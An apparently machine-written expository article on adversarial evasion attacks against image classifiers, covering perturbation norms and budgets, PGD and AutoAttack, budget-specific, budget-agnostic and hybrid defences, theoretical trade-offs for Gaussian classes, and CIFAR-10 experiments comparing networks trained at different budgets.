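# Budget-specific, budget-agnostic and hybrid defences against adversarial evasion of classifiers

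## Evasion attacks, perturbation budgets and the three kinds of defence

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained classifier mislabels it. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In image experiments, the alteration is often too small for a person to notice. Evasion leaves the classifier unchanged, unlike poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model before it is deployed.

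Evasion attacks are older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the earliest known instances to 1988 and cites work from 2004 against the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently showed that an attacker can compute adversarial examples, including against neural networks, by following the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the classifier's error.

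NIST classifies evasion as an integrity violation, in which an attacker uses control over a deployed system's inputs to make it produce wrong outputs. It also classifies attackers by their knowledge of the model. White-box attackers have full knowledge, black-box attackers can do little more than submit inputs and read the outputs, and gray-box attackers fall in between. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks against agentic systems (software that acts on its own towards a goal). The 2025 edition supplies the settled definitions until NIST finalises the draft.

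### Measuring the size of a change

Evasion makes sense as a problem only if the attacker is limited in some way. An attacker who may replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck will get the label "truck", but that label will be correct. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation set, which is the set of altered inputs the attacker may choose from. It usually contains everything within a distance ε (epsilon) of the original input, and ε is called the perturbation budget.

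The distance needs a definition. To a classifier, a colour image is a long list of numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Write δ (delta) for the list of changes the attacker makes to them. Three measures of the size of δ are common:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
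- The L0 norm is the count of numbers that change at all, whatever the amount.

The most common budget in image experiments is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it on the 0-to-1 scale. The budget lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value in the image independently by up to 8, or about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a red value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since values cannot go below zero.

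One change can be much larger than another under one norm and much smaller under a different norm. The table compares two changes to an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of photographs in ten classes.

| Change | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 3,072 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 |

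The two perturbations have nearly the same L2 norm, but the single white pixel has an L-infinity norm about thirty times larger and an L0 norm about a thousand times smaller. A perturbation budget must therefore specify which norm it uses.

No classifier can stay accurate at every budget either. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform mid-grey, to which a classifier can give only one label. With ten equally common classes, it would therefore label at most 10% of the images correctly.

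### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Adversarial training builds a defence around a chosen ε by training the classifier on attacked inputs. As an optimisation problem it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a training input, y its true label, θ the classifier's parameters and L the loss, which grows as the classifier's output moves away from y. The maximum selects the most damaging change δ within the budget for each input, the expectation averages that damage over the training data, and the minimum adjusts θ to make the average as small as possible. The budget ε appears only in the constraint on δ. If ε is 8/255, a change of 9/255 does not affect the objective, and accuracy usually drops when attacks exceed the training budget.

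Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which for the L-infinity norm runs as follows:

1. Start from the original input plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value. Its sign tells the attacker whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.
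3. Move every value by a small fixed step, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Project back into the perturbation set: return any value that has moved more than ε from its original to the edge of the permitted interval, and any value outside the 0-to-1 range to the end of that range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

With a budget of 8 and a step of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, a random start might move the red value in the earlier example from 120 to 123. If the gradient stays positive for three rounds, the value climbs to 125, 127 and 129, and the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient then turns negative, the next value is 126. For an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole of δ until its length is no more than ε. The older Fast Gradient Sign Method takes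 only one step.

Adversarial training runs this loop inside every update of θ. With ten rounds of PGD, each update needs ten extra gradient computations, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. Vassilev and colleagues list this extra computation as a drawback, along with lower accuracy on unattacked inputs (clean accuracy).

Researchers also use PGD to test a finished defence. They report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried at a given budget. A weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is. PGD can fail because its step size is badly chosen. It can also fail because of gradient masking, where the defence makes the gradients useless for finding adversarial examples even though many remain nearby.

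AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, deals with part of this. It is a fixed set of four attacks that the tester does not have to tune. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses, so one may still work when the other's loss gives a poor signal. The third searches for the nearest point at which the label changes. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so it may work where gradient masking has made the others fail. An input counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

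But a battery of attacks assembled in advance cannot allow for the peculiarities of a defence invented later. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence, for instance by running the gradient through a filter that the defender has placed in front of the classifier. The NIST taxonomy treats adaptive attacks as a form of white-box attack. Vassilev and colleagues complain that the field has repeatedly published defences tested only against weak attackers, and they cite one study whose adaptive attacks got past 13 of them. A high AutoAttack score is therefore fairly good evidence of robustness for an adversarially trained network, whose gradients an attacker can follow directly, but much weaker evidence for a system with extra processing steps.

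### Fixed budgets, smallest changes and the budget curve

PGD is a fixed-budget attack: the attacker names ε first and then does as much damage as possible within it. Wu, Cinà and colleagues (2025), in *HORNET*, set this family beside minimum-norm attacks, which turn the problem round. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)\neq y, \quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

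The subscript p is the norm the attacker chooses, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image with d values. DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack and Fast Minimum Norm are well-known attacks of this kind.

A fixed-budget attack shows only whether it succeeds on each input at one budget, whereas a minimum-norm attack measures the distance to the smallest successful change it finds, and these distances give robust accuracy at every budget. In an invented example with five test images, a minimum-norm attack finds L-infinity distances of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14 for classifier A and 1, 1, 1, 30 and 40 for classifier B, in units of 1/255. The zero belongs to an image that A mislabels without any attack. Each classifier's robust accuracy at a given budget is the fraction of images whose distance is larger than that budget.

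| Budget (in units of 1/255) | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 60% | 40% |
| 8 | 40% | 40% |
| 12 | 20% | 40% |
| 16 | 0% | 40% |

Plotting each column against the budget gives a budget curve. The two classifiers would appear equal if they were tested only at 8/255. The curves show that A is better against attacks of 2/255 to 4/255, and that B is better on clean images and against large attacks. Most disputes about budget-specific and budget-agnostic defences concern the shape of this curve, so a result at a single budget cannot settle them.

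Budget curves, like any other attack result, can overstate robustness. The minimum-norm attack may miss the nearest adversarial example and record too large a distance, so the measured curve is only an upper bound on the true one.

The two families of attack also overlap despite their different formulas, since an attacker can run a fixed-budget attack repeatedly while adjusting ε. HORNET, a method by Wu and colleagues, does this for an attacker who cannot see inside the target. It crafts an adversarial example on a substitute model and tries it on the target, doubling the budget until an attempt succeeds. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the largest budget known to fail and the smallest known to work, until it runs out of queries.

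### Sorting defences by what they assume about size

In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues name three classes of mitigation that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomized smoothing (taking the most likely label when random noise is added to the input) and formal verification (proving mathematically that no permitted change alters the label). These classes group defences by mechanism. Defences can also be grouped by what the defender assumes about the size of the attack, and defences in the same NIST class can differ in that assumption.

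A budget-specific defence is trained for one chosen perturbation budget or offers a guarantee at that budget. A simple example is a network adversarially trained with PGD at 8/255. Its developers can say exactly which attacks they prepared it for.

A budget-agnostic defence sets no limit on the size of the attack. One example is purification, in which the defender cleans the input before passing it to an ordinary classifier. A typical purifier adds random noise to the image to mask the attacker's perturbation, then removes the noise with a model trained only on clean images, without specifying any ε.

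A hybrid defence combines protection at a known budget with some protection at other or unknown budgets. For example, one could put a detector that rejects heavily altered inputs in front of the network trained at 8/255. The network would handle small attacks, and the detector might catch large ones.

A defence labelled "budget-agnostic" may still depend on a budget. The purifier's designer had to decide how much noise to add. Too little leaves a large attack in place, and too much wipes out the object in the picture. The noise level therefore fixes the range of attack sizes that the purifier can handle, though nobody wrote that range down as ε. Such a setting is an implicit budget, as are the spread of the noise in randomized smoothing and the threshold at which a detector rejects an input. Testing can also introduce an implicit budget. If the designers try several noise levels and keep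 the one with the best robust accuracy at 8/255, they have tuned the defence to 8/255. A useful check for any defence in this class is to ask which of its settings would have to change if attacks became twice as large.

### Attackers who keep to no budget

The budget is the defender's assumption, and nothing binds an attacker to it. Vassilev and colleagues collect real cases that illustrate this. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks, used deepfakes or presented images of somebody else. Another study found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation or considering ε. The sample excludes pages that the detector confidently passed, so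 it cannot show how common more sophisticated attacks are. Cropping a few pixels off the edge of a logo can shift everything else in the frame, which may be a very large change by all three norms even though a reader sees the same logo.

Attackers who do use optimisation may have a reason to exceed a small budget. A minimum-norm example lies just across the boundary between two labels, and the position of that boundary differs slightly from model to model. Wu and colleagues note that such examples often fail when transferred from a substitute model to an unknown target, while larger fixed-budget changes transfer better. However, people or a detector may notice the larger changes.

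These cases depart from the defender's assumption in two ways. An over-budget attack is larger than the defence was built for, such as an L-infinity change of 16/255 against a network trained at 8/255. A crop, a rotation or a sticker on a road sign is an attack of another type. A network may keep its accuracy as L-infinity attacks grow from 8/255 to 16/255 and still fail against the sticker, which changes one patch of the image a great deal and leaves most of it untouched. An attack can also be both over budget and of another type. The white pixel in the first table exceeds the L-infinity budget of 8/255 thirty times over, whereas an L2 attack no longer than 8/255 stays within it, because no single value can change by more than that. A published claim that a defence resists "unseen attacks" may refer to larger attacks, attacks of other types or both, so the reader has to check which attacks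 the researchers ran.

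## Mathematical results on whether the best classifier depends on the budget

If one classifier had the lowest error at every perturbation budget, a defender would have no reason to choose a budget at all. Whether such a classifier exists depends on how the data are distributed, and for simple distributions there are exact answers. In this section, the best classifier at a budget is the one with the lowest error under the worst attack within that budget, among classifiers that must label every input. (Allowing rejection changes the mathematics.)

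### A threshold between two classes

Suppose each input is a single number. Positive inputs follow a normal distribution with mean +2, negative inputs follow one with mean −2, and both distributions have variance 1. The classifier labels inputs above a threshold t as positive and those below it as negative. An attacker can shift any input by up to ε, where ε < 2.

The worst attack lowers every positive input by ε and raises every negative input by ε. The classifier then faces the same problem as before, but with the centres at m and −m, where m = 2 − ε. Write p for the share of inputs that are positive and Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The error under attack is

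$$E(t) = p\,\Phi(t-m) + (1-p)\,\Phi(-t-m)$$

Raising t loses more positive inputs (the first term) and saves more negative ones (the second). The error is lowest where these effects cancel, which is where the two shifted bell curves, weighted by class frequency, have the same height:

$$p\,e^{-(t-m)^2/2} = (1-p)\,e^{-(t+m)^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms leaves 2tm = ln((1 − p)/p), so the best threshold is

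$$t^* = \frac{\ln\big((1-p)/p\big)}{2(2-\epsilon)}$$

When the classes are equally frequent, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is 0 at every budget. Attacks still raise the error, from 2.3% without an attack to 15.9% at a budget of 1, but no other threshold would give a lower error.

If only 10% of inputs are positive, the numerator becomes ln 9, about 2.20, and the best threshold rises from 0.55 at a budget of 0 to 1.10 at a budget of 1 and 2.20 at a budget of 1.5. As the attack pushes the classes together, an input carries less information about its class, so the class frequencies should count for more.

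| Threshold | Error with no attack | Error at ε = 1 | Error at ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (best at 0) | 1.2% | 8.7% | 18.4% |
| 0.87 (compromise) | 1.5% | 7.2% | 14.1% |
| 1.10 (best at 1) | 1.9% | 7.0% | 12.2% |
| 2.20 (best at 1.5) | 5.8% | 8.9% | 9.9% |

Preparing for a budget of 1 when nobody attacks raises the error from 1.2% to 1.9%. Ignoring an attack of size 1 raises it from 7.0% to 8.7%. These increases are modest, and a defender who knows only that the budget lies between 0 and 1 can reduce them by using a threshold of 0.87, which comes within about a quarter of a percentage point of the best error at both ends of that range. Larger mismatches raise the error more. At a budget of 1.5, the threshold chosen for clean data has an error of 18.4%, which is worse than the 10% from labelling everything negative.

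The overall error also does not show how many rare-class inputs are missed. At a budget of 1, the threshold of 1.10 misses 54% of positive inputs, while the threshold of 0.55 misses 33%. The higher miss rate would be undesirable if the positives were tumours or malware. If a missed positive is weighted nine times as heavily as a false alarm, the weights exactly offset the class frequencies and the best threshold is 0 at every budget. The dependence on ε therefore comes from the class frequencies and error weights together, and changing the weights may remove or create it.

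### Gaussian classes with many measurements

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to Gaussian classes in any number of dimensions, meaning classes whose inputs scatter normally around a centre. For two such classes with the same spread in every direction and an attacker with an L2 budget, only an input's position along the line between the centres matters, so the calculation reduces to the one above. If the classes are equally frequent, the best classifier for clean data is also the best under attack, but otherwise no classifier minimises both the error on clean data and the error under attack. More data, more computing power or a different training method cannot remove this conflict, because it exists even when the defender knows the distributions exactly.

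The proof is harder than the one-dimensional example suggests, because under attack the label can't be chosen separately at each point. Without an attacker, the best label at a point is the class most probable there, but under attack that label also determines whether nearby inputs are safe. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with three classes along a line, whose frequencies are 35%, 30% and 35%. On clean data, the best classifier assigns an interval around zero to the middle class. Under attack, a classifier that never uses the middle label can be better, because an attacker can push inputs across both edges of that interval.

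When the three classes are centred at −2, 0 and 2 with unit variance, the best symmetric rule with three labels has an error of 31.3% at a budget of 0.3, against 33.1% for the rule that drops the middle class. At a budget of 0.4, the three-label rule is worse, with an error of 35.4% against 33.8%. Near a budget of 0.35, the width of the best rule's middle interval jumps from about 1.8 to zero. Dobriban and colleagues prove that such jumps occur with three classes but not with two. Near a jump, a small mistake about the budget can mean deploying a classifier of the wrong shape, although the two candidates have nearly equal error at the jump itself.

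Equal frequencies are also not enough when the budget is in the L-infinity norm. A linear classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who can move every measurement by ε can lower the score of a correctly labelled input by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the closed-form error given in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021). A classifier that combines many weak signals therefore gives the attacker many measurements through which to lower the score.

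*Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani, 2021) studies a problem with ten measurements and two equally common classes. One measurement has a mean of +2 or −2 depending on the class, and the other nine have means of +0.5 or −0.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The best rule for clean data weights each measurement in proportion to its mean. Its error rate is below 0.0001% without an attack but 58% at a budget of 1, which is worse than guessing.

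The best rule under attack is the minimax rule, which minimises the maximum error the attacker can cause. It first shrinks every mean towards zero by ε and drops the measurements whose means reach zero. At a budget of 1, only the strong measurement remains, and the error is 0.003% without an attack and 2.3% with an attack at the full budget. In this setting, the minimax rule is the same for every budget from 0.5 up to 2, because all of them eliminate the nine weak measurements. A defender who is sure that the budget falls in this range therefore doesn't need its exact value, but below 0.5 the best classifier depends on the budget.

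### Estimating the attack instead of assuming the worst

The minimax rule discards weak measurements even when the actual attack is too small to reverse them. Puranik and colleagues propose the generalized likelihood ratio test (GLRT) as an alternative. For each class, the test looks for the permitted perturbation that would best explain the input if that class were the true one. It then compares what remains unexplained and picks the class with the smaller remainder. With Gaussian noise and an L-infinity budget, the remainder for class k is

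$$C_k = \sum_i \max\big(0,\; |x_i-\mu_{k,i}|-\epsilon\big)^2$$

where x is the input and μ<sub>k</sub> the centre of class k. Take one measurement with a value of 1.4, class means of +0.9 and −0.9, and a budget of 1. The value lies 0.5 from the positive mean, which an attack could explain entirely, so it adds nothing to the positive class's remainder. It lies 2.3 from the negative mean, of which an attack could explain 1, so it adds 1.3² = 1.69 to the other remainder. The measurement counts in favour of the positive class, whereas the minimax rule would have dropped it because 0.9 is less than 1.

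The test estimates the perturbation, but its formula still caps that estimate at ε. In *Adversarially Robust Classification Based on GLRT*, the shorter first version of the work, Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani (2020) expect the test to adapt to the attack's strength only below ε. The test is a budget-specific defence designed to lose less when the attacker uses only part of the budget.

Their main example has 20 measurements and noise of standard deviation 1. Two measurements have means of ±1.1, the other 18 have means of ±0.9, and both robust rules assume a budget of 1. The figures in the table come from applying their formulas to this example. The GLRT figures use a normal approximation, which is rough with only 20 measurements.

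| Actual attack | Best rule for clean data | Minimax rule | GLRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.01% | 6.0% | about 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 19.8% | about 5% |
| 1 | 63% | 44% | about 62% |

Against weak attacks, GLRT is far better than the minimax rule, which discards 18 of its 20 measurements. But the undefended rule is better than GLRT at attack sizes 0 and 0.5, and at the full budget GLRT is almost as bad as no defence. Puranik and colleagues prove that GLRT's error under the worst attack approaches the minimax error as the noise becomes small, and they describe the two as competitive in their simulations. This example is too noisy for that result to help. In the ten-measurement setting, where the noise is half as large, GLRT's error under the full attack is roughly 10% by the same approximation, compared with 2.3% for the minimax rule and 58% for the undefended rule.

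The example also favours GLRT on weak attacks by design. GLRT's advantage there comes from measurements whose means are smaller than the assumed budget but larger than the actual attack, and when the attack is 0.5, 18 of the 20 measurements meet this condition. A more general advantage of GLRT is that it applies directly to problems with many classes, for which nobody has derived the minimax rule in this setting.

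### When the classifier must be learned from data

The results so far apply when the defender knows the class distributions. In practice, the defender must estimate the boundary from n labelled examples. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) works out how the budget should affect that estimate when the boundary may have almost any shape.

Their classifier divides the input space into small cells and, within each, fits a smooth curve to the share of positive examples. The width of the cells, h, controls the amount of smoothing. Narrow cells follow fine detail but contain few examples, so chance has more influence on the fit. The best width depends on the number of input dimensions d and on a smoothness parameter β, which is larger when the probability of the positive class changes more gradually from place to place. It also depends on the budget,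 which Zhang and colleagues write as r and measure in the L2 norm on inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. When the data are equally smooth in every direction, the best width has the order

$$h \approx \max\left(n^{-1/(2\beta+d)},\; r^{1/(\beta+1)}\right)$$

The term with r comes from comparing two ways to classify a strip of width h where the positive class is slightly more likely, surrounded by negative territory. If the classifier marks the strip as positive, an attacker can push inputs across its edges, and the share of inputs exposed is roughly r. If the classifier marks the strip as negative, it gives a share h of the inputs the less likely label, but the added error per input is only about h<sup>β</sup> because the two classes are almost equally likely there. The total added error is therefore about h<sup>β+1</sup>. This is smaller than r when h is below r<sup>1/(β+1)</sup>, so the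 best classifier ignores any detail narrower than that.

The budget affects the best width only when the budget term is larger than the sample-size term. For example, in one dimension with β = 1, 1,000 examples and the constants that the theory leaves open set to 1, the sample-size term is 0.1. A budget of 0.0025 gives a budget term of 0.05, so the best width stays at 0.1 and the defender can ignore the attacker when choosing it. A budget of 0.04 gives a budget term of 0.2, which doubles the best width. The two terms are equal at a budget of 0.01, and above that the best width depends on the budget.

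With a million examples, the sample-size term shrinks to 0.01 and the changeover comes at a budget of 0.0001. The smaller budget of 0.0025 now matters, since it requires a width of 0.05. More data makes the best classifier more dependent on the budget, because the defender can estimate details that a small attack could exploit. Adding dimensions makes it less dependent. With 100 dimensions and a million examples, the sample-size term is about 0.87, so each cell would span nearly the whole range of every input. These rates are weak evidence about images, which have thousands of dimensions and much more structure than the theory assumes.

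Zhang and colleagues also measure how much robustness a defender must give up to keep clean accuracy. They cap the clean excess error, which is the error on unattacked inputs beyond the lowest any classifier can achieve. Under a tight cap, the defender must keep most of the fine detail, which leaves the classifier more vulnerable to attack. A looser cap allows wider cells, which reduce the damage from attacks. Once the cells reach the best width for the given budget, loosening the cap further does not help.

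For one dimension with β = 1, a moderate share of ambiguous inputs and a budget of n<sup>−1/2</sup>, they find that, with no cap, the excess error under attack shrinks like n<sup>−3/8</sup>. If the defender insists on the best possible rate for clean data, it shrinks like n<sup>−1/3</sup>. Again setting the constants to 1, the excess errors for a million examples are 0.56% and 1%. Their ratio, n<sup>1/24</sup>, grows without limit, but so slowly that it is only 1.8 at that sample size. The two goals do conflict, but a defender might reasonably ignore the conflict in this case.

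Their practical method, ALPHA, chooses the cell widths from the data. It requires the budget r as an input, but not the smoothness of the problem. ALPHA excludes any width below r and keeps the widths with the lowest error on held-out examples attacked at radius r. "Adaptive" in their theorem refers to the smoothness of the data and how many inputs lie near the boundary, and an unknown budget would need a different method.

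In a simulation with 400 examples, Zhang and colleagues compared widths chosen on attacked held-out data with widths chosen on clean held-out data. The advantage of choosing on attacked data grew with the budget, and error on clean data rose only modestly. They also tested ALPHA on 569 breast-tumour records with three measurements each. They set up all five methods in the comparison for a radius of 0.08 and tested them at 17 radii from 0 to 0.08. ALPHA's average error was 6.4%, compared with 6.8% for a neural network adversarially trained with PGD and 8.9% and 9.6% for two nearest-neighbour methods. The test included no attacks above 0.08, so it does not show how the methods perform when an attack exceeds the budget they were set up for.

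### The argument from separated classes

All the conflicts above arise because the classes overlap, so some inputs could belong to either. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that standard image datasets have little such overlap. A picture of a dog, for example, is rarely also a picture of a truck. If the classes lie far enough apart, one classifier can be perfect at many budgets.

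If any two possible examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can label each input by the class of the nearest possible example. An attacker who moves a dog picture by less than r leaves it within r of the dog class and more than r from every other class, so the label stays "dog". The rule does not depend on the budget, and it makes no errors at any budget below r. Yang and colleagues divide all the distances by r in their proof to show that the underlying function changes slowly, but this does not affect which class is nearest.

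They then measured the smallest L-infinity distance between training images with different labels in four datasets. The argument can apply only to budgets up to half that distance.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
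| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.09 |

For CIFAR-10, the budget could rise from the usual 8/255 to about 27/255 before the condition failed. For SVHN, the limit is lower, about 12/255. These figures exclude a few bad examples. SVHN contained one very noisy image and one image that appeared twice with different labels, and Restricted ImageNet contained two noisy images and three pairs of duplicates. When duplicates have different labels, no classifier can get both right, even without an attacker.

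The theorem assumes that the defender knows every possible dog picture, whereas the measurements cover only those in the dataset. Collecting more images can lower the smallest measured distance but never raise it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and reply that close pairs must be rare if none turned up in the test sets. That is a fair answer for benchmark accuracy but a weaker one for security, since an attacker can search for rare inputs.

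Separation between the classes also does not make the nearest training image a reliable guide. A new dog picture could lie 0.30 from the nearest dog in the training set and 0.25 from the nearest truck. The nearest-image rule would then label the dog a truck, even if every distance between the classes exceeded 0.212, as in CIFAR-10. The perfect classifier uses the full set of possible dogs, which a learner can only estimate from a sample.

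Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training and two related methods had large gaps between training and test accuracy, with and without attacks. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gaps for the two related methods. They conclude that the conflict between clean and robust accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. A single classifier for many budgets may well exist for CIFAR-10, but defenders cannot yet find it with 50,000 training images, so they may still have to choose which budget to favour.

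The separation argument also applies only to the norm in which the distances were measured. L2 budgets, crops and rotations each need their own measurement. The argument does not apply in domains where the same observable features can belong to either class, because the classes overlap. Adversarial pruning, an earlier method that Yang and colleagues discuss, handles overlap by deleting training examples until the remaining classes are 2r apart. The deletions depend on r, so when classes overlap, the classifier again depends on the budget.

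### Learning when the perturbation set is unknown

A defender may not know the perturbation set, or may know it only as "changes a person would not notice". Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, study what a learning algorithm can achieve without knowing the set if it can query an attacker. They model the attacker as an oracle, a procedure that the algorithm can call without seeing how it works. A perfect attack oracle takes a classifier and a labelled example, and either confirms that no permitted change causes an error or returns a change that does.

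Their simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, works as follows:

1. Start with any classifier from a chosen family.
2. Submit the classifier and the next training example to the oracle.
3. If the oracle returns a successful attack, add the attacked input to a list with its correct label and update the classifier.
4. Continue cycling through the training set until one complete pass produces no successful attack.

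The number of updates depends on the family's Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner when examples arrive one at a time and some classifier in the family labels them all correctly. For a family of 1,024 thresholds on a line, the dimension is 10, because a good learner can eliminate half of the remaining candidates with each mistake. To reach a robust error of 1% with 95% confidence, CycleRobust would need 1,300 training examples and 13,000 oracle calls, up to a constant factor. The guarantee holds for perturbation sets of any size or shape, as long as some threshold in the family resists the set completely.

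The Gaussian classes in the threshold example overlap, so they do not meet that last condition. Montasser and colleagues give a second algorithm for such cases, whose robust error is at most about twice the best in the family. They can remove the factor of two, but the number of oracle calls then grows exponentially with the number of training examples.

Their results also show that a family is learnable in this way if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. The family of all thresholds on the real line has infinite Littlestone dimension, so even the one-dimensional classifier from the start of this section cannot be learned this way unless the defender first rounds the possible thresholds to a finite grid. For such a grid, any algorithm needs a number of oracle calls at least proportional to the Littlestone dimension in the worst case. This bound holds even if the algorithm knows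 the data distribution perfectly, because it needs the calls to find out which perturbation set the attacker is using.

The learning algorithm is not given the perturbation set, but somebody has to program that set into the oracle. If the oracle searches only within 8/255, the resulting classifier has a guarantee only within 8/255. The defender can easily change the perturbation set without rewriting the training procedure, and can cover several sets by calling one oracle for each, but still has to decide which budget to use. Covering several budgets in the same norm means covering the largest, which can raise the clean error. In the threshold example, preparing for a budget of 1.5 raises it from 1.2% to 5.8%.

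Practical attacks such as PGD are imperfect oracles because they can miss errors. For these, Montasser and colleagues guarantee low error only against future attacks by the same attacker using the same method. They also consider a defender who keeps learning from a real attacker after deployment. Whenever an attack succeeds, the defender learns the true label and updates the classifier. If some classifier in the family resists every permitted attack, the number of successful attacks cannot exceed the family's Littlestone dimension, which is 10 for the grid of 1,024 thresholds. The defender does not have to specify a perturbation set for this guarantee, but must be able to survive the successful attacks and recognise each one afterwards.

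## Experiments that train at one budget and attack at another

The mathematical results cover simple distributions, so researchers use experiments to measure how much accuracy a neural network loses on real images when the attack budget differs from the training budget. They adversarially train several networks, called specialists, each at a single budget, and attack each one at a range of budgets.

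### A matrix of specialists

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained five copies of ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. One copy trained on clean images only, and the others trained with PGD at L-infinity budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Each copy then faced 20 rounds of PGD at each of these budgets. Hou and Liu used the copies as baselines for their own network, which takes the budget as an extra input. The table gives the percentage of test images that each copy labelled correctly, with the best result in each column in bold.

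| Training budget | No attack | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **95.09** | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | **86.80** | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | **79.28** | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | **65.71** | **43.10** |

In four of the five columns, the best specialist is the one whose training budget matches the attack. The exception is 4/255, where the 8/255 specialist scores 65.71% and the matched specialist 65.51%. That difference is 20 of the 10,000 test images, and Hou and Liu report one figure per cell, with no measure of variation between training runs. Still, the 8/255 specialist also scores higher at 4/255 under AutoAttack, with 56.97% against 56.07%.

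Hou and Liu found the same thing when they repeated the experiment with a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, and two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), which made six combinations of dataset and network in total. Specialists with a larger budget than the attack's were available for attacks of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. In 6 of these 18 cases, the specialist trained at the next larger budget beat the one trained at the attack's budget. A specialist trained below the attack's budget never came first.

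Underestimating the attack also lowers accuracy more than overestimating it, at least when images are attacked. The 2/255 specialist scores 14.4 points below the 8/255 specialist against attacks of 8/255, while the 8/255 specialist trails by only 3.5 points against attacks of 2/255. On clean images, however, the 8/255 specialist is 7 points worse than the 2/255 specialist.

A defender who knows only that the budget lies between 0 and 8/255 could reasonably choose the 4/255 specialist. It is at most 6.6 points behind the best network in any column, whereas the 8/255 specialist is up to 11.0 points behind and the 2/255 specialist up to 14.4. This choice resembles the compromise threshold in the Gaussian example. Comparing the networks this way gives every column equal weight. A defender who expects few attacks would instead give more weight to clean accuracy and train at a smaller budget.

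No attack in the matrix exceeds 8/255, so the most robust specialist is never tested above its training budget. The other specialists are, and their results depend heavily on the attack method. At eight times its training budget, the 1/255 specialist scores 20.5% against PGD but only 7.1% against AutoAttack.

### Attacks above the training budget

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy declines at about the same rate above the training budget as below it. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained 13 ResNet-18 networks at budgets from 0 to 12/255 and attacked them with 20 rounds of PGD. The network trained at 8/255 loses between 8 and 10 points with each 2/255 increase in the attack budget, scoring 76.7% at 2/255, 68.5% at 4/255, 58.6% at 6/255, 48.8% at 8/255, 39.6% at 10/255 and 31.2% at 12/255.

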